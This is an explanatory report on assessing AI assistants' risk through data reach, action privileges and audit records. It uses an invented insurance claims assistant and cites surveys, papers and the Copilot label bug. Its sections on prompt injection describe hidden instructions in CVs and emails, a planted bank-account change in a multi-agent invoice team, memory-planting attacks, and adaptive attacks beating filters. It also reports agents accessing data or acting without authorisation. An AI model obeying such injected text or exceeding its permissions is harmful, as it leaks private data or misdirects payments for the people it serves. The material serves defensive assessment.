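# Assessing the risk of AI assistants by data access, action privileges and audit records

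## The parts of an AI assistant and the three questions an assessment asks

An AI assistant is a language model connected to data sources and tools, which let it look things up and act for a user or an organisation. Many sources call such a system an agent. Typical jobs include searching documents, drafting and sending emails, updating records and opening support tickets, according to the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre. Any chatbot can give a wrong answer, but an assistant connected to a mailbox and a payment system can also send a file to the wrong person or pay a fraudster, and it can do so many times before anyone notices.

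Organisations can assess the risk of an AI assistant before they connect it to their systems and again while it is in use. One method is to ask three questions. What data can the assistant reach? Which actions can it take without effective human control? Can investigators reconstruct its retrievals and tool calls after an incident? The way an assistant works is the reason to ask these questions and not only whether the model is good.

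### The parts

An AI assistant is built around a model, which takes in text and produces text, including plans for tasks of several steps. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists several other parts. The developer's standing instructions set the assistant's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier work. Tools are functions in other systems that the assistant can use, for example to send an email or change a record. Controls restrict what the assistant can see and do, or hold an action until a person approves it. Logs record what happened.

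Retrieval and credentials also matter a great deal to an assessor. Retrieval fetches documents or records and places them in the model's input, so the model can use them in an answer. Credentials are the accounts and keys the assistant's software uses to sign in to other systems. Those systems typically check what the account is allowed to do, but not the purpose of a request. An assistant whose account has broad permissions therefore has broad access, even if its instructions describe a narrow job.

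The claims assistant is an invented example of such a system. The insurer it works for and the figures in the example are also invented.

| Feature | The claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Data it reads | A mailbox that outsiders write to, a claims database and 200,000 documents, 3,000 of them with medical data |
| Access of a typical clerk, for comparison | 20,000 documents |
| Actions | Edits claim records, sends email to any address, makes payments |
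| Payments without approval | Up to €500, with no daily cap |
| Human approval | Two clerks approve everything larger, 400 requests per working day |
| Logs | Prompts and tool names for 30 days, but no retrieved passages and no tool arguments |

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a clerk asks the claims assistant whether a customer's repair invoice has arrived, and tells it to pay the invoice if the claim covers the repair. The model and the software around it then work through a loop. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the general pattern, which in this case would run as follows:

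1. The application, meaning the insurer's own software around the model, sends the model the clerk's request, the standing instructions and a description of each tool.
2. The model replies with a tool call. This is a structured request that contains the name of a tool, here a mailbox search, and its arguments, here the customer's name.
3. The application signs in to the mailbox, runs the search and sends the emails it finds back to the model, along with everything that came before.
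4. The model replies with more tool calls, one to look up the claim and another to pay €380 to the garage. The application runs each of them and returns the result.
5. The model replies with ordinary text for the clerk, and the loop ends.

The model can only request actions, such as this payment. Conventional software receives the request and can compare the amount with a limit, hold the payment for a clerk or refuse it. The same software handles every tool name and argument, so it could store both, but the claims assistant's logs keep only the names. They would show that the payment tool ran, but not that €380 went to this garage or which email led to the payment.

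The organisation has less control over some tools. Anthropic runs web search, page fetching and code execution on its own servers, where it can repeat the loop several times. The insurer's software usually receives the results only once the work is complete, so a check there would come too late to stop those calls.

### Prompt injection

When the application returns the search results, the model receives emails from strangers in the same input as the insurer's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction from its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions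 and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may follow it even though the CV was only supposed to be data.

Engineers have removed the same weakness from older systems. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so people could whistle commands to the switch. The problem ended when AT&T moved the signals to a separate channel. Databases achieve a similar separation with parameterised queries. The programmer writes the command in advance, and the database treats whatever a user types only as a value.

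A language model receives instructions and data in one sequence of text and predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all of it. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate injection attacks on databases. Developers can mark outside text with special delimiters or warn the model not to obey it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful practices that create no hard security boundary.

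Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the difficulty into mathematics. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the word "write" gets the same list whether it comes from the operator or from a stranger's email. Suppose an ideal detector had to tell the two origins apart from the model's internal numbers alone, with trusted and untrusted text equally common. Its error rate would be

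error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if both kinds of text produce the same spread of numbers and 1 if the two spreads never overlap. A distance of 0.9 would still leave the detector wrong 5% of the time. Untrusted text also feeds into the same computation that produces tool calls, and no finite amount of training can cover every possible way of encoding an attack. From these steps the authors prove that such a model cannot guarantee that its tool calls will stay the same when an attacker changes only the encoding of a text and leaves its meaning alone.

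The proof is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Pant and colleagues assume, rather than derive, an overlap in the numbers deeper inside the model, which reflect context as well as the single word. Their guarantee also concerns only encoding, so a model could satisfy it and still obey a plainly worded hostile email. The absence of a guarantee does not establish how often models fail. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, records successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's recent Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor says no other known benchmark has succeeded against that model, which suggests that such attacks have become difficult but not impossible.

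The proof in the mathematical paper does not cover systems in which software outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead. This exception is the most useful part of the paper for an assessor. David C takes a similar position on practical grounds and recommends safeguards that limit what the system can do, because an injection could at worst give an attacker direct use of every tool the assistant has.

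### Action-space and autonomy

How bad that worst case is depends on two properties that are easy to confuse. The first is the range of actions the assistant can take, which IMDA calls its action-space and which depends on its tools and their permissions. The second is autonomy, the degree to which the assistant can decide for itself how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. Autonomy ranges from a person approving every action to the assistant working alone, with people at most checking its actions afterwards.

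An assistant can have high autonomy and a small action-space, or the reverse. IMDA gives the example of a software engineering assistant. One version can search and read any file to diagnose a fault but cannot change files or contact outside systems, so it has a good deal of autonomy and a small action-space. Another version can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step, so it has a large action-space and little autonomy. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes a robot vacuum cleaner as having medium autonomy but low authority, the Forum's word for what a system has permission to do.

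In IMDA's list of risk factors, the scope of an assistant's actions affects how severe a failure would be, while its autonomy affects how likely a failure is. An assistant can have different levels of autonomy for different actions. The claims assistant uses the same tool for all payments, but it can pay €500 on its own and must wait for a clerk before it pays €501.

IMDA advises organisations to enforce approval rules in the system itself where they can, because a model may lose track of rules in its prompt or an attacker may bypass them. If the insurer only wrote "ask a clerk before paying more than €500" into the model's instructions, the rule would be one more piece of text in the input, and the model might follow a hostile email instead.

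### The three questions

The read-only assistant in IMDA's example can open any file but counts as having a small action-space. Those files might include salaries, passwords or medical letters. An assessment based only on actions would rate this assistant as fairly harmless, so data access needs a separate question.

*What data can the assistant reach?* Its data reach is everything it can obtain through its credentials, connectors and memory, whether or not its task needs it. The claims assistant can obtain ten times as many documents as a typical clerk is allowed to open.

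*Which actions can it take without effective human control?* This question covers both action-space and autonomy. Control is effective when a person has the information, time, skill and authority to stop or undo an action before it does harm, so an approve button alone is not enough.

*Can investigators reconstruct what the assistant read and did?* Records prevent little harm by themselves, but they determine how an organisation can respond afterwards. If the claims assistant leaked medical documents, the insurer would need to know how many customers were affected. Without a record of what the assistant retrieved, the insurer might have to treat all 3,000 medical documents as exposed.

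Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose *AgentRiskBOM*, an inventory format for AI assistants, and list review questions that closely match these three. They explain that existing inventories fall short because a list of an assistant's software components may show that it includes a browser library, but not whether it can send an external email without approval.

Tests of the model can show how often it makes mistakes or follows hostile text, but they, too, cannot show what it has access to in a particular company. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) observes that the same underlying agent can carry different risks depending on its tools, its memory and the checks on its most serious actions. If the insurer limited the claims assistant to the 20,000 documents a clerk may open and allowed it to email only existing customers, a successful injection could do far less damage. The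 model's test scores would not change, and the list of software components could stay the same.

### What organisations say about their own assistants

Many organisations would struggle to answer all three questions. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers that the security vendor Illumio published in October 2026. Seventy per cent said that AI in their organisation now decides and acts alone in matters that a person had to approve a year earlier. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

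*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports incidents from the previous year: 26% of respondents said an AI agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval, 24% said AI had accessed data it should not have reached, and 24% said it had produced or triggered an unauthorised action.

Illumio sells software that restricts which systems on a network can reach one another, so it has a commercial interest in telling companies to limit what AI can reach. The figures also reflect only what decision-makers believe about their organisations, since nobody inspected their logs or asked them to reconstruct an incident. Some of the 49% have probably never had to reconstruct one. The 70% figure does not distinguish companies that let AI reset passwords from those that let it move money.

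The drop from 84% to 49% is more informative than either number because both answers come from the same survey. Respondents seem less confident about visibility when the question is more specific. Wording also matters between surveys. *The State of the Agent* (2026), by Rubrik Zero Labs, part of another security vendor, surveyed 1,625 IT and security leaders, and only 23% reported full visibility into their agents, according to Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*. Pogorelec covered another survey the same month as Illumio's in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026), and 77% of the companies in it hesitated to let AI act without human approval. That is compatible with Illumio's 70%, since a company can hand over some decisions and hesitate about the rest.

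The Cloud Security Alliance's survey *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) found that 68% of organisations could not clearly tell AI agents' activity from people's, which would hamper any investigation. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, again from a vendor, found that 94% of enterprises trusted that their agents did not have excessive permissions, but only 33% enforced this. An assessor should therefore find out what an assistant can reach by checking its permissions directly, rather than relying on the owner's account of them.

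## What data the assistant can reach

Before checking an assistant's permissions directly, an assessor needs a list of places to look. *Know Your Risks*, Stanford's guidance on AI agents, recommends preparing by making an inventory of agents and mapping their data flows. For a single assistant, the inventory lists every source it can read, including any that nobody intends it to use.

### The inventory

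The assistant's obvious routes to data are its connectors, the software links that somebody set up so it could do its job. Unused connectors are easier to miss. Microsoft (2026) lists dormant connections among the misconfigurations in Copilot Studio, its software for building agents, because they leave old privileged access in place. Microsoft offers a ready-made search for unused connections that still sign in as the agent's author.

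Passwords and keys on the machine where the assistant runs also belong in the inventory. A key to another system gives the assistant access to everything that key opens, so a list of connectors alone can be incomplete. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) tested an agent in an environment whose settings contained secrets. Without safeguards, the agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs. Ten runs of a scenario designed to expose a weakness cannot show how common that weakness is in companies.

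For each source, the assessor records which account the assistant signs in with and how sensitive the data is. A single sensitivity label is too coarse for a database. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates three checks, all outside the model: whether the user may see this person or company, whether the user may use this area of the business's data, and which fields the software should hide. A clerk might be allowed to look up a customer and see the repair invoice but not the diagnosis in an injury claim. The first check has to happen before the assistant lists any matches. Otherwise, if a clerk searches for a common surname and the assistant lists three matching customers, the clerk learns that all three have claims.

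Memory needs its own entry because an assistant may learn something from one person and repeat it to another. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) measured this by assembling 100,000 model inputs from stored memories without checking who was asking, and 82% contained at least one item that the person was not entitled to see. When the software checked entitlement before ranking the memories, none did. Keeping each session's memory separate also prevented leaks but lost useful material. The share of permitted evidence among the top five results was 0.233 lower than with the entitlement check.

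The last entries are copies, which include the text a search index holds from the original documents and any data kept in caches and logs. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) uses the term "secondary leakage" for data that reaches administrators or outside observers through such systems without appearing in an answer to a user.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, stores prompts and replies in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. The New Zealand Public Service Commission's *M365 Copilot Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) gives their retention period as indefinite in some places and as 30 days in others. An assessor should therefore take the period from the system's settings rather than from a policy document.

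For the claims assistant, the inventory would start like this:

| Source | Sensitive content | What the assessor still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Whatever customers and strangers send | Whether it contains medical letters that nobody has labelled |
| Claims database | Details of claims and payments | Which fields the assistant's account can read |
| 200,000 documents | 3,000 with medical data | How many of the 3,000 the asking clerk may open |
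| Logs | Prompts from the last 30 days, with any customer details that clerks typed | Who can read the logs |

### Delegated and service identity

The account the assistant uses often matters more than the number of data sources. An assistant with a delegated identity signs in on behalf of the person asking and has that person's access, while one with a service identity has its own account and permissions. Stanford places Microsoft 365 Copilot and similar personal assistants in the first group, and assistants for internal work such as sorting IT tickets in the second. These internal assistants run under departmental or service accounts, "frequently with elevated privileges".

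| | Delegated identity | Service identity |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can read | What the asking user may read | What its own account may read |
| Work without a signed-in user | Usually impossible | Possible |
| Main exposure | Files that colleagues shared too widely | Files that the asking user may not open |

The claims assistant has its own account, called a service identity. Suppose a clerk asks it to summarise a doctor's report that the clerk is not allowed to open. The document store receives the request from the assistant's account, which has permission, and returns the report, which the model then summarises for the clerk. This happens without a break-in and with every system working as designed. If the assistant can open 200,000 documents, including all 20,000 that the clerk can open, the clerk is not allowed to open the other 180,000, or 90% of the total.

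Goel describes the same problem in a company where an assistant for developers runs under the company's credentials. Developers can ask it for source code they have no permission to open. An attacker who takes over one developer's account can do the same, so even a junior employee's password becomes valuable.

Some assistants use a third kind of identity, the personal account of whoever built them. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio warns that users of such an agent might retrieve information that only its maker is allowed to see. People can have ordinary reasons for building one, such as saving colleagues trouble. Duffy (2026) asked on a Microsoft forum how to make an agent use his own read-only access to ServiceNow, a system for managing support requests, because his teammates had no access. This would share his access with everyone who could use the agent.

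Sources disagree about how often agents use their creator's credentials by default. TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* quotes a researcher at the security vendor BeyondTrust as saying that Copilot Studio defaults to the creator's credentials. In its documentation, Microsoft says only that both options are available by default, and Duffy found that the agent asked his teammates to sign in themselves. An assessor therefore has to check each connection. As of July 2026, a feature to stop people sharing agents that rely on their creators' credentials was still listed as "in development" (Microsoft, 2026).

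Goel's remedy is an on-behalf-of token, a temporary credential that lets the assistant act for a user without exceeding that user's rights. This requires extra infrastructure and can complicate work that involves several systems. It also doesn't suit tasks that run without a user. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail once an administrator forbids the use of their makers' credentials, because nobody is there to sign in. If the claims assistant sorted new emails overnight, it would need a service account. The insurer could limit that account to the mailbox and use on-behalf-of tokens when clerks ask questions.

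### Checking permissions during retrieval

Delegated identity is simplest when the assistant queries the original system, which checks the user's rights at that moment. Many assistants instead search an index, which stores the text of documents in chunks. The index needs its own record of who may read what.

Azure AI Search, for example, can apply the access permissions of files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, to search results. During indexing, the software copies each file's text and its access control list, the list of users and groups who may open it. Microsoft instructs developers to attach this list to every chunk of text because the service filters chunks individually. According to Microsoft's overview of document-level access, when a user asks a question, the service compares the identity and groups in the user's sign-in token with the stored lists and returns only the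 chunks that match.

The stored lists can go out of date. In a preview version from May 2026, the indexing software detects a change to a single file's own permissions on its next successful run, but not a change to a site, library or folder whose files inherit their permissions. If the insurer removed a clerk's access to a folder of fraud investigations, SharePoint would refuse the clerk's next attempt to open a file there. An assistant using this index could still return passages from those files to the clerk until an administrator ordered a permissions resync.

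Microsoft supports up to 1,000 permission entries per SharePoint file and warns that the search service may not enforce any beyond that. The software that builds the index needs broad rights of its own, in some configurations full control of every site, so it belongs in the inventory. Microsoft recommends querying SharePoint directly for organisations that need its full permission rules.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 118 studies of retrieval systems, concludes that checking permissions late is far riskier than checking them early. It cites a 2026 study by Namboothiri in which software that fetched the best matches before checking permissions exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. In other studies, checks inside the database engine eliminated leaks between customers who shared a system.

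However, filtering after the search does not always leak data. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* also tested such a filter, and no forbidden item reached the model. The two studies probably counted different things. Namboothiri's figure may include text that the search software fetched but the model never received.

A late filter can also leave too few results. Suppose the claims assistant fetched the 20 best matches from all 200,000 documents and then removed those the clerk may not open. If relevance had nothing to do with permission, 90% of the matches would disappear, leaving two on average. The chance of losing all 20 would be

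0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

Clerks mostly ask about their own claims, so the real losses would be smaller. A check before the search avoids the problem altogether.

The riskiest design is to give the model all the data and instruct it to withhold some. *Contextual Candour* (2026) tested models on material of mixed sensitivity, with a policy on what each role may learn. Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open model, leaked protected information in 46.5% of cases. The rate fell to 10.4% when the stronger GPT-5.1 filtered its answers, and to 6.3% with special training of the small model. Newer models may do better, but a model cannot leak a passage that never enters its input.

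Filters on the wording of answers have a similar weakness. In an experiment in *Protection Is Not One Event*, such a filter stopped the model from copying long passages word for word. A persistent questioner with three attempts still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model, because the model could paraphrase them.

According to the survey, good results warrant caution because researchers usually tested their own defences, and claims of zero leakage almost always depended on fragile assumptions such as perfectly clean permission data. An assessor can test for leakage directly by signing in as an ordinary clerk and asking the assistant for documents the clerk should not see, including some whose permissions changed the day before.

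### Sensitivity labels and the Copilot bug

A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential" on a file or email. Organisations can attach rules to a label, such as one that says an AI assistant must not process the content. Such a rule can apply even when the user is allowed to read the file.

In early 2026 one of these rules failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the fault on 21 January. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. TahawulTech reported that the notice also appeared on a support site for NHS staff in England.

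The OECD incident-monitor entry *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, describes the result of the bug as privacy breaches. Microsoft disputed that anyone had gained unauthorised access, according to Turner's *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot*. The NHS told the BBC that the contents of any processed emails would have stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information had been exposed.

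Microsoft's defence is reasonable as far as permissions go, since the emails were in the users' own folders. But customers had set up the rule to keep labelled emails away from Copilot even when users could read them, and it failed. Drafts and sent messages can also include earlier emails from other people. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* assumes Copilot could read whole threads this way.

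A simple test could have revealed the fault. Office365ITPros sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and, after the fix had arrived, asked Copilot about the project. Copilot withheld the content but said that an internal reference existed. An assessor could repeat the test in every folder and document store that a rule should cover. Even when the rule works, confirming that an email exists may reveal too much about a secret merger or an investigation.

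### Files that people shared too widely

An assistant that enforces permissions correctly can still expose the wrong files if those permissions are too broad. Suppose a manager once shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company and forgot about it. Employees could have opened it for years, but they would have needed to know where it was. An assistant that searches by meaning can find it when an employee asks what a team leader earns, and the permission check will pass because the employee has access. This problem is usually called oversharing, and delegated identity does not prevent it.

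The Public Service Commission concluded that Copilot amplifies this existing risk. It scored the risk of disclosure through wrong permissions at 18 (High) without controls and 13 (Moderate) with existing measures. The owners of the most sensitive sites had checked who had access, and the Commission had blocked Copilot from three sites, including one with information about survivors of abuse in state care. Managers tried the tool before other staff, and most of the apparent errors they reported came from misunderstandings, user mistakes or access that people had forgotten they had.

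The risk score was 13 at the time of approval in April 2026. The Commission expected it to fall to 5, or Low, after further work, which included checking the permissions on the rest of SharePoint. Nobody had yet done that check.

Labels help only if people apply them. The Commission had fewer than 30 SharePoint documents formally labelled Restricted, but thought staff had probably uploaded more without the label. It therefore also blocked Copilot from unlabelled files that contained "Restricted" as a classification marking. IBD (2025), the information security service for Dutch municipalities, warned that Copilot will not take the sensitivity of data into account if the data is unlabelled and access rights are loose.

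Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery setting can hide entire SharePoint sites from Copilot. This is a sensible temporary measure, but it does not change who can open the files. The permanent fix is to correct the permissions, starting with sensitive files that everyone in the organisation can open.

### Aggregation

Permissions and labels apply to one item at a time, but harmless items can reveal something sensitive when an assistant combines them. Suppose a customer of the insurer cancels a holiday, asks for post to go to a hospital ward, and mentions in a motor claim that a doctor has forbidden driving for six months. Together, these items suggest a serious condition, possibly epilepsy, even if none of them has a medical label. A clerk handling the motor claim would probably never read the other two, but an assistant asked to summarise everything about the customer could put all three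 in one paragraph.

The Public Service Commission treated aggregation as a separate risk and scored it at 9 before controls and 6 after. Its controls were mostly rules and training that tell staff to check personal information and use it lawfully, along with protections built into Copilot. They depend heavily on the person reading the answer, who has already seen the combined information.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes the right to access data from the right to draw inferences from it. Software can check access rights fairly easily, but inference rights are harder to check because nobody can list every combination of data that might reveal a secret. An assessor can at least look for risky pairs of sources, such as travel claims and motor claims, and ask whether any task needs both. If none does, the insurer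 can keep them apart, which prevents many of these inferences without predicting each one.

### What SURF found at the supplier

An organisation's own permissions do not cover the data that its supplier collects while people use the assistant. This data collection was a large part of the data protection impact assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot for SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions. Such an assessment studies the risks to the people whose data an organisation uses, and the law requires one in some cases.

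The first version, from December 2024, identified four high risks. SURF advised institutions not to let staff and students use Copilot, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025). The Dutch central government published its own findings at the same time in SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024). According to Privacy-Web, the high risks in that assessment included the re-identification of people from usage data that Microsoft kept for an unknown period, and economic or social harm to people from generated texts with false personal data.

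In September 2025, after Microsoft had taken or announced measures against all four risks, SURF revised its advice and urged restraint instead of opposing all use. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lists two medium and nine low risks. The medium risks were inaccurate personal data in answers and the retention of usage data for 18 months.

According to PPC Land, investigators intercepted Copilot's network traffic and found 208 types of telemetry events, the reports that software automatically sends to its maker. An inventory based only on an organisation's own connectors would have missed these events.

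In *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, Kimmijser reported in May 2026 that the latest revision gave the same advice and that the two medium risks remained. He works for Microsoft, and his article emphasises that organisations may use Copilot, whereas SURF's own summary had emphasised caution.

Another organisation cannot simply adopt SURF's ratings. They cover one paid licence for education, and Privacy Company warns that the risks rated low are low only if institutions take the recommended measures, such as blocking access to the Bing search engine. Published assessments also go out of date quickly. The Danish equivalent, Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), was in its second version less than three months after the first.

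### What the task needs

Once the inventory is complete, the assessor can compare what the assistant can reach with what its work requires. Delegated identity would reduce the claims assistant's reach from 200,000 documents to the clerk's 20,000 when it answers questions. A clerk may need all 20,000 over months of varied work, but to find out whether a repair invoice has arrived and the claim covers it, the assistant needs only the documents for one claim, the policy terms and a few database fields.

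The insurer could therefore filter by claim number before each search begins. *Know Your Risks* recommends similar limits by folder, label or individual record. The filter should take the number from the claim the clerk has open, because the model could choose a wrong number or take one from a hostile email. The assistant needs none of the 3,000 medical documents for repair invoices, so the insurer could exclude them from this task. It does need some for injury claims, and the insurer could let it open those only for clerks who already have permission to read them.

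Limiting an assistant to one claim at a time would prevent it from detecting that a garage has sent the same invoice for three different cars. The insurer could give fraud checks to a separate assistant with access to invoices but not medical files. Before settling on limits for the claims assistant, the insurer could rerun a week of ordinary requests with the reduced access and count how many fail. The claims assistant would still need access to the mailbox because invoices arrive there, even though it is also the source where strangers can write anything.

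## How private data leaves when the assistant reads hostile text

Strangers can email the claims assistant, and the harm a hostile email can do depends on what actions the assistant can take. Because it can send email to any address, an instruction to collect medical reports could result in those reports being sent to the stranger. If it could only show answers to the clerk who asked, the same instruction might produce nothing worse than a strange answer on the clerk's screen. The assistant can read the same data in both cases, so an assessor needs to rate its action privileges as well as its data access.

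Many working systems have at least part of this combination. In the survey behind *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 69.0% of deployed agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data and 65.5% took live input from users. These figures do not show how many agents did both, or how many of the users were outsiders. Six of the teams interviewed for the paper gave their agents read-only access.

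### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave the dangerous combination its name. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three properties:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images could reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to steal data

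To steal private data this way, an attacker needs text that steers the model, data worth stealing and a way to send that data out. If the assistant can't reach such data or can't send it out, the theft fails even if the model fully obeys the hostile text.

A single tool can supply all three properties. Willison's example is a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. An assistant could use it to read private code and public issues, which anyone can file. The assistant could also create pull requests (proposed code changes), which outsiders can read if the project is public. A reviewer who approves tools one at a time can miss the problem when the properties come from different tools. Willison worries most about people who connect tools themselves, because no vendor has checked the combination.

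The trifecta covers only data theft. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant obeys, the user misses the deadline, although no data has left the mailbox.

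### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to harm of this kind. It broadens the second property to include sensitive systems and the third to include any action that changes state, such as editing a record, deleting a file or making a payment.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs |
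| Access | Access to private data | B: the agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data |
| Effect | External communication that could carry data to a thief | C: the agent can change state or communicate externally |

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session. A new session starts with a fresh input, so hostile text from the old one does not carry over. An agent that needs all three in one session should not work autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

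Meta took the name from a guideline for Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is based on. According to Willison (2025), the guideline allows programmers to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Meta explains the rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises new emails, searches old ones and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam email with an instruction to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them. Email-Bot reads the spam (A), can open the inbox (B) and can send email (C), so the attack can succeed. The developers can prevent it in three ways:

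- **Keep B and C.** Email-Bot processes emails only from trusted senders, such as close friends, and the spam never reaches the model.
- **Keep A and C.** Email-Bot has no access to sensitive data or systems, for example because it runs in a test environment. It may obey the spam, but it has nothing to steal.
- **Keep A and B.** Email-Bot sends new emails only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

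An agent may also switch from one pair to another within a session. It could search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The change has to last for the rest of the session, because any hostile text from the web is still in the model's input.

### What two properties still allow

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called the rule the best practical advice available while no reliable defence exists. But the rule is a minimum, and some harm is still possible with any two of the properties.

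An assistant that reads untrusted text and can change state can do damage even without access to private data. For example, an assistant that reads a public contact form and can edit a company's website might obey an instruction in the form to delete the price list. An early diagram of the rule marked this combination as safe, and the label was changed to "lower risk" after critics objected. Property B also covers sensitive systems, which arguably include the website, and in that case the assistant would have all three properties. This resolves part of the objection, but only if somebody recognises the website as sensitive during the assessment.

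With A and B, the assistant can still mislead the person who reads its answer. A hostile email might cause it to report that an invoice matches a claim, and a clerk who trusts the report would then make the payment. With B and C, there is no attacker, but the assistant can still email the wrong customer.

Meta acknowledges most of this. In its limitations section, it says the rule cannot prevent agent mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in answers. It also says a design can satisfy the rule and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning, and it describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

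The rule can be hard to apply. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an annotated copy of Meta's article, raises the problem of telling untrusted spam from private mail in the same inbox. It also questions whether a change to the agent's own memory counts as a change of state. Memory changes should count, because an instruction stored in memory can survive into a session that looks clean. This has happened in Microsoft Copilot. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports on CoSnitch, a chain of flaws found by the security company Varonis that combined malicious links with planted memories. Microsoft has fixed it.

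Teams of agents create another gap, because the rule applies to one agent at a time. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a team of five agents that processes invoices for a small firm. One agent reads suppliers' emails and can do nothing else, while others see private records and can approve payments or make them. Each agent satisfies the rule, but they pass text to one another. Alhindi therefore checks the whole team. Let R(U) be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, directly or through other agents, and R(P) the set that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if

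some agent in R(U) ∩ R(P) can change state or send something out.

Four of the five agents failed this check. Alhindi then sent the team a genuine invoice with a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank account. The instruction reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of those it changed the account. The attacker received no money because the team had approved the invoices with the old account details, but the next payment would have gone to the new account.

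Alhindi fixed this by replacing the agent that read emails with an ordinary program that extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the instruction reached any agent. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the figure of 7 in 40 is a poor guide to current systems, but the route the instruction took would exist with any model.

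### How well filters work

Organisations need such restrictions because filters cannot catch every injection before the model reads it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors that screen tool call results. To compare them fairly, Liu set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of harmless results. The best one caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office and banking tasks, and all of the attacks in a customer service simulation.

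Other detectors did far worse, and their scores on one benchmark did not reliably predict their scores on another. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on a benchmark that resembled its training data and 2.1% on AgentDojo. False alarm rates at the detectors' normal settings ranged from zero to over 90%. PIGuard flagged a harmless confirmation that a password had changed, and would have stopped about 60% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks. An organisation should therefore test a detector on its own assistant's emails and records before buying it.

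Even the good results are upper limits, because Liu used fixed attacks from public benchmarks and a real attacker can adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which Willison summarises, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks and defeated 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Human competitors defeated all 12.

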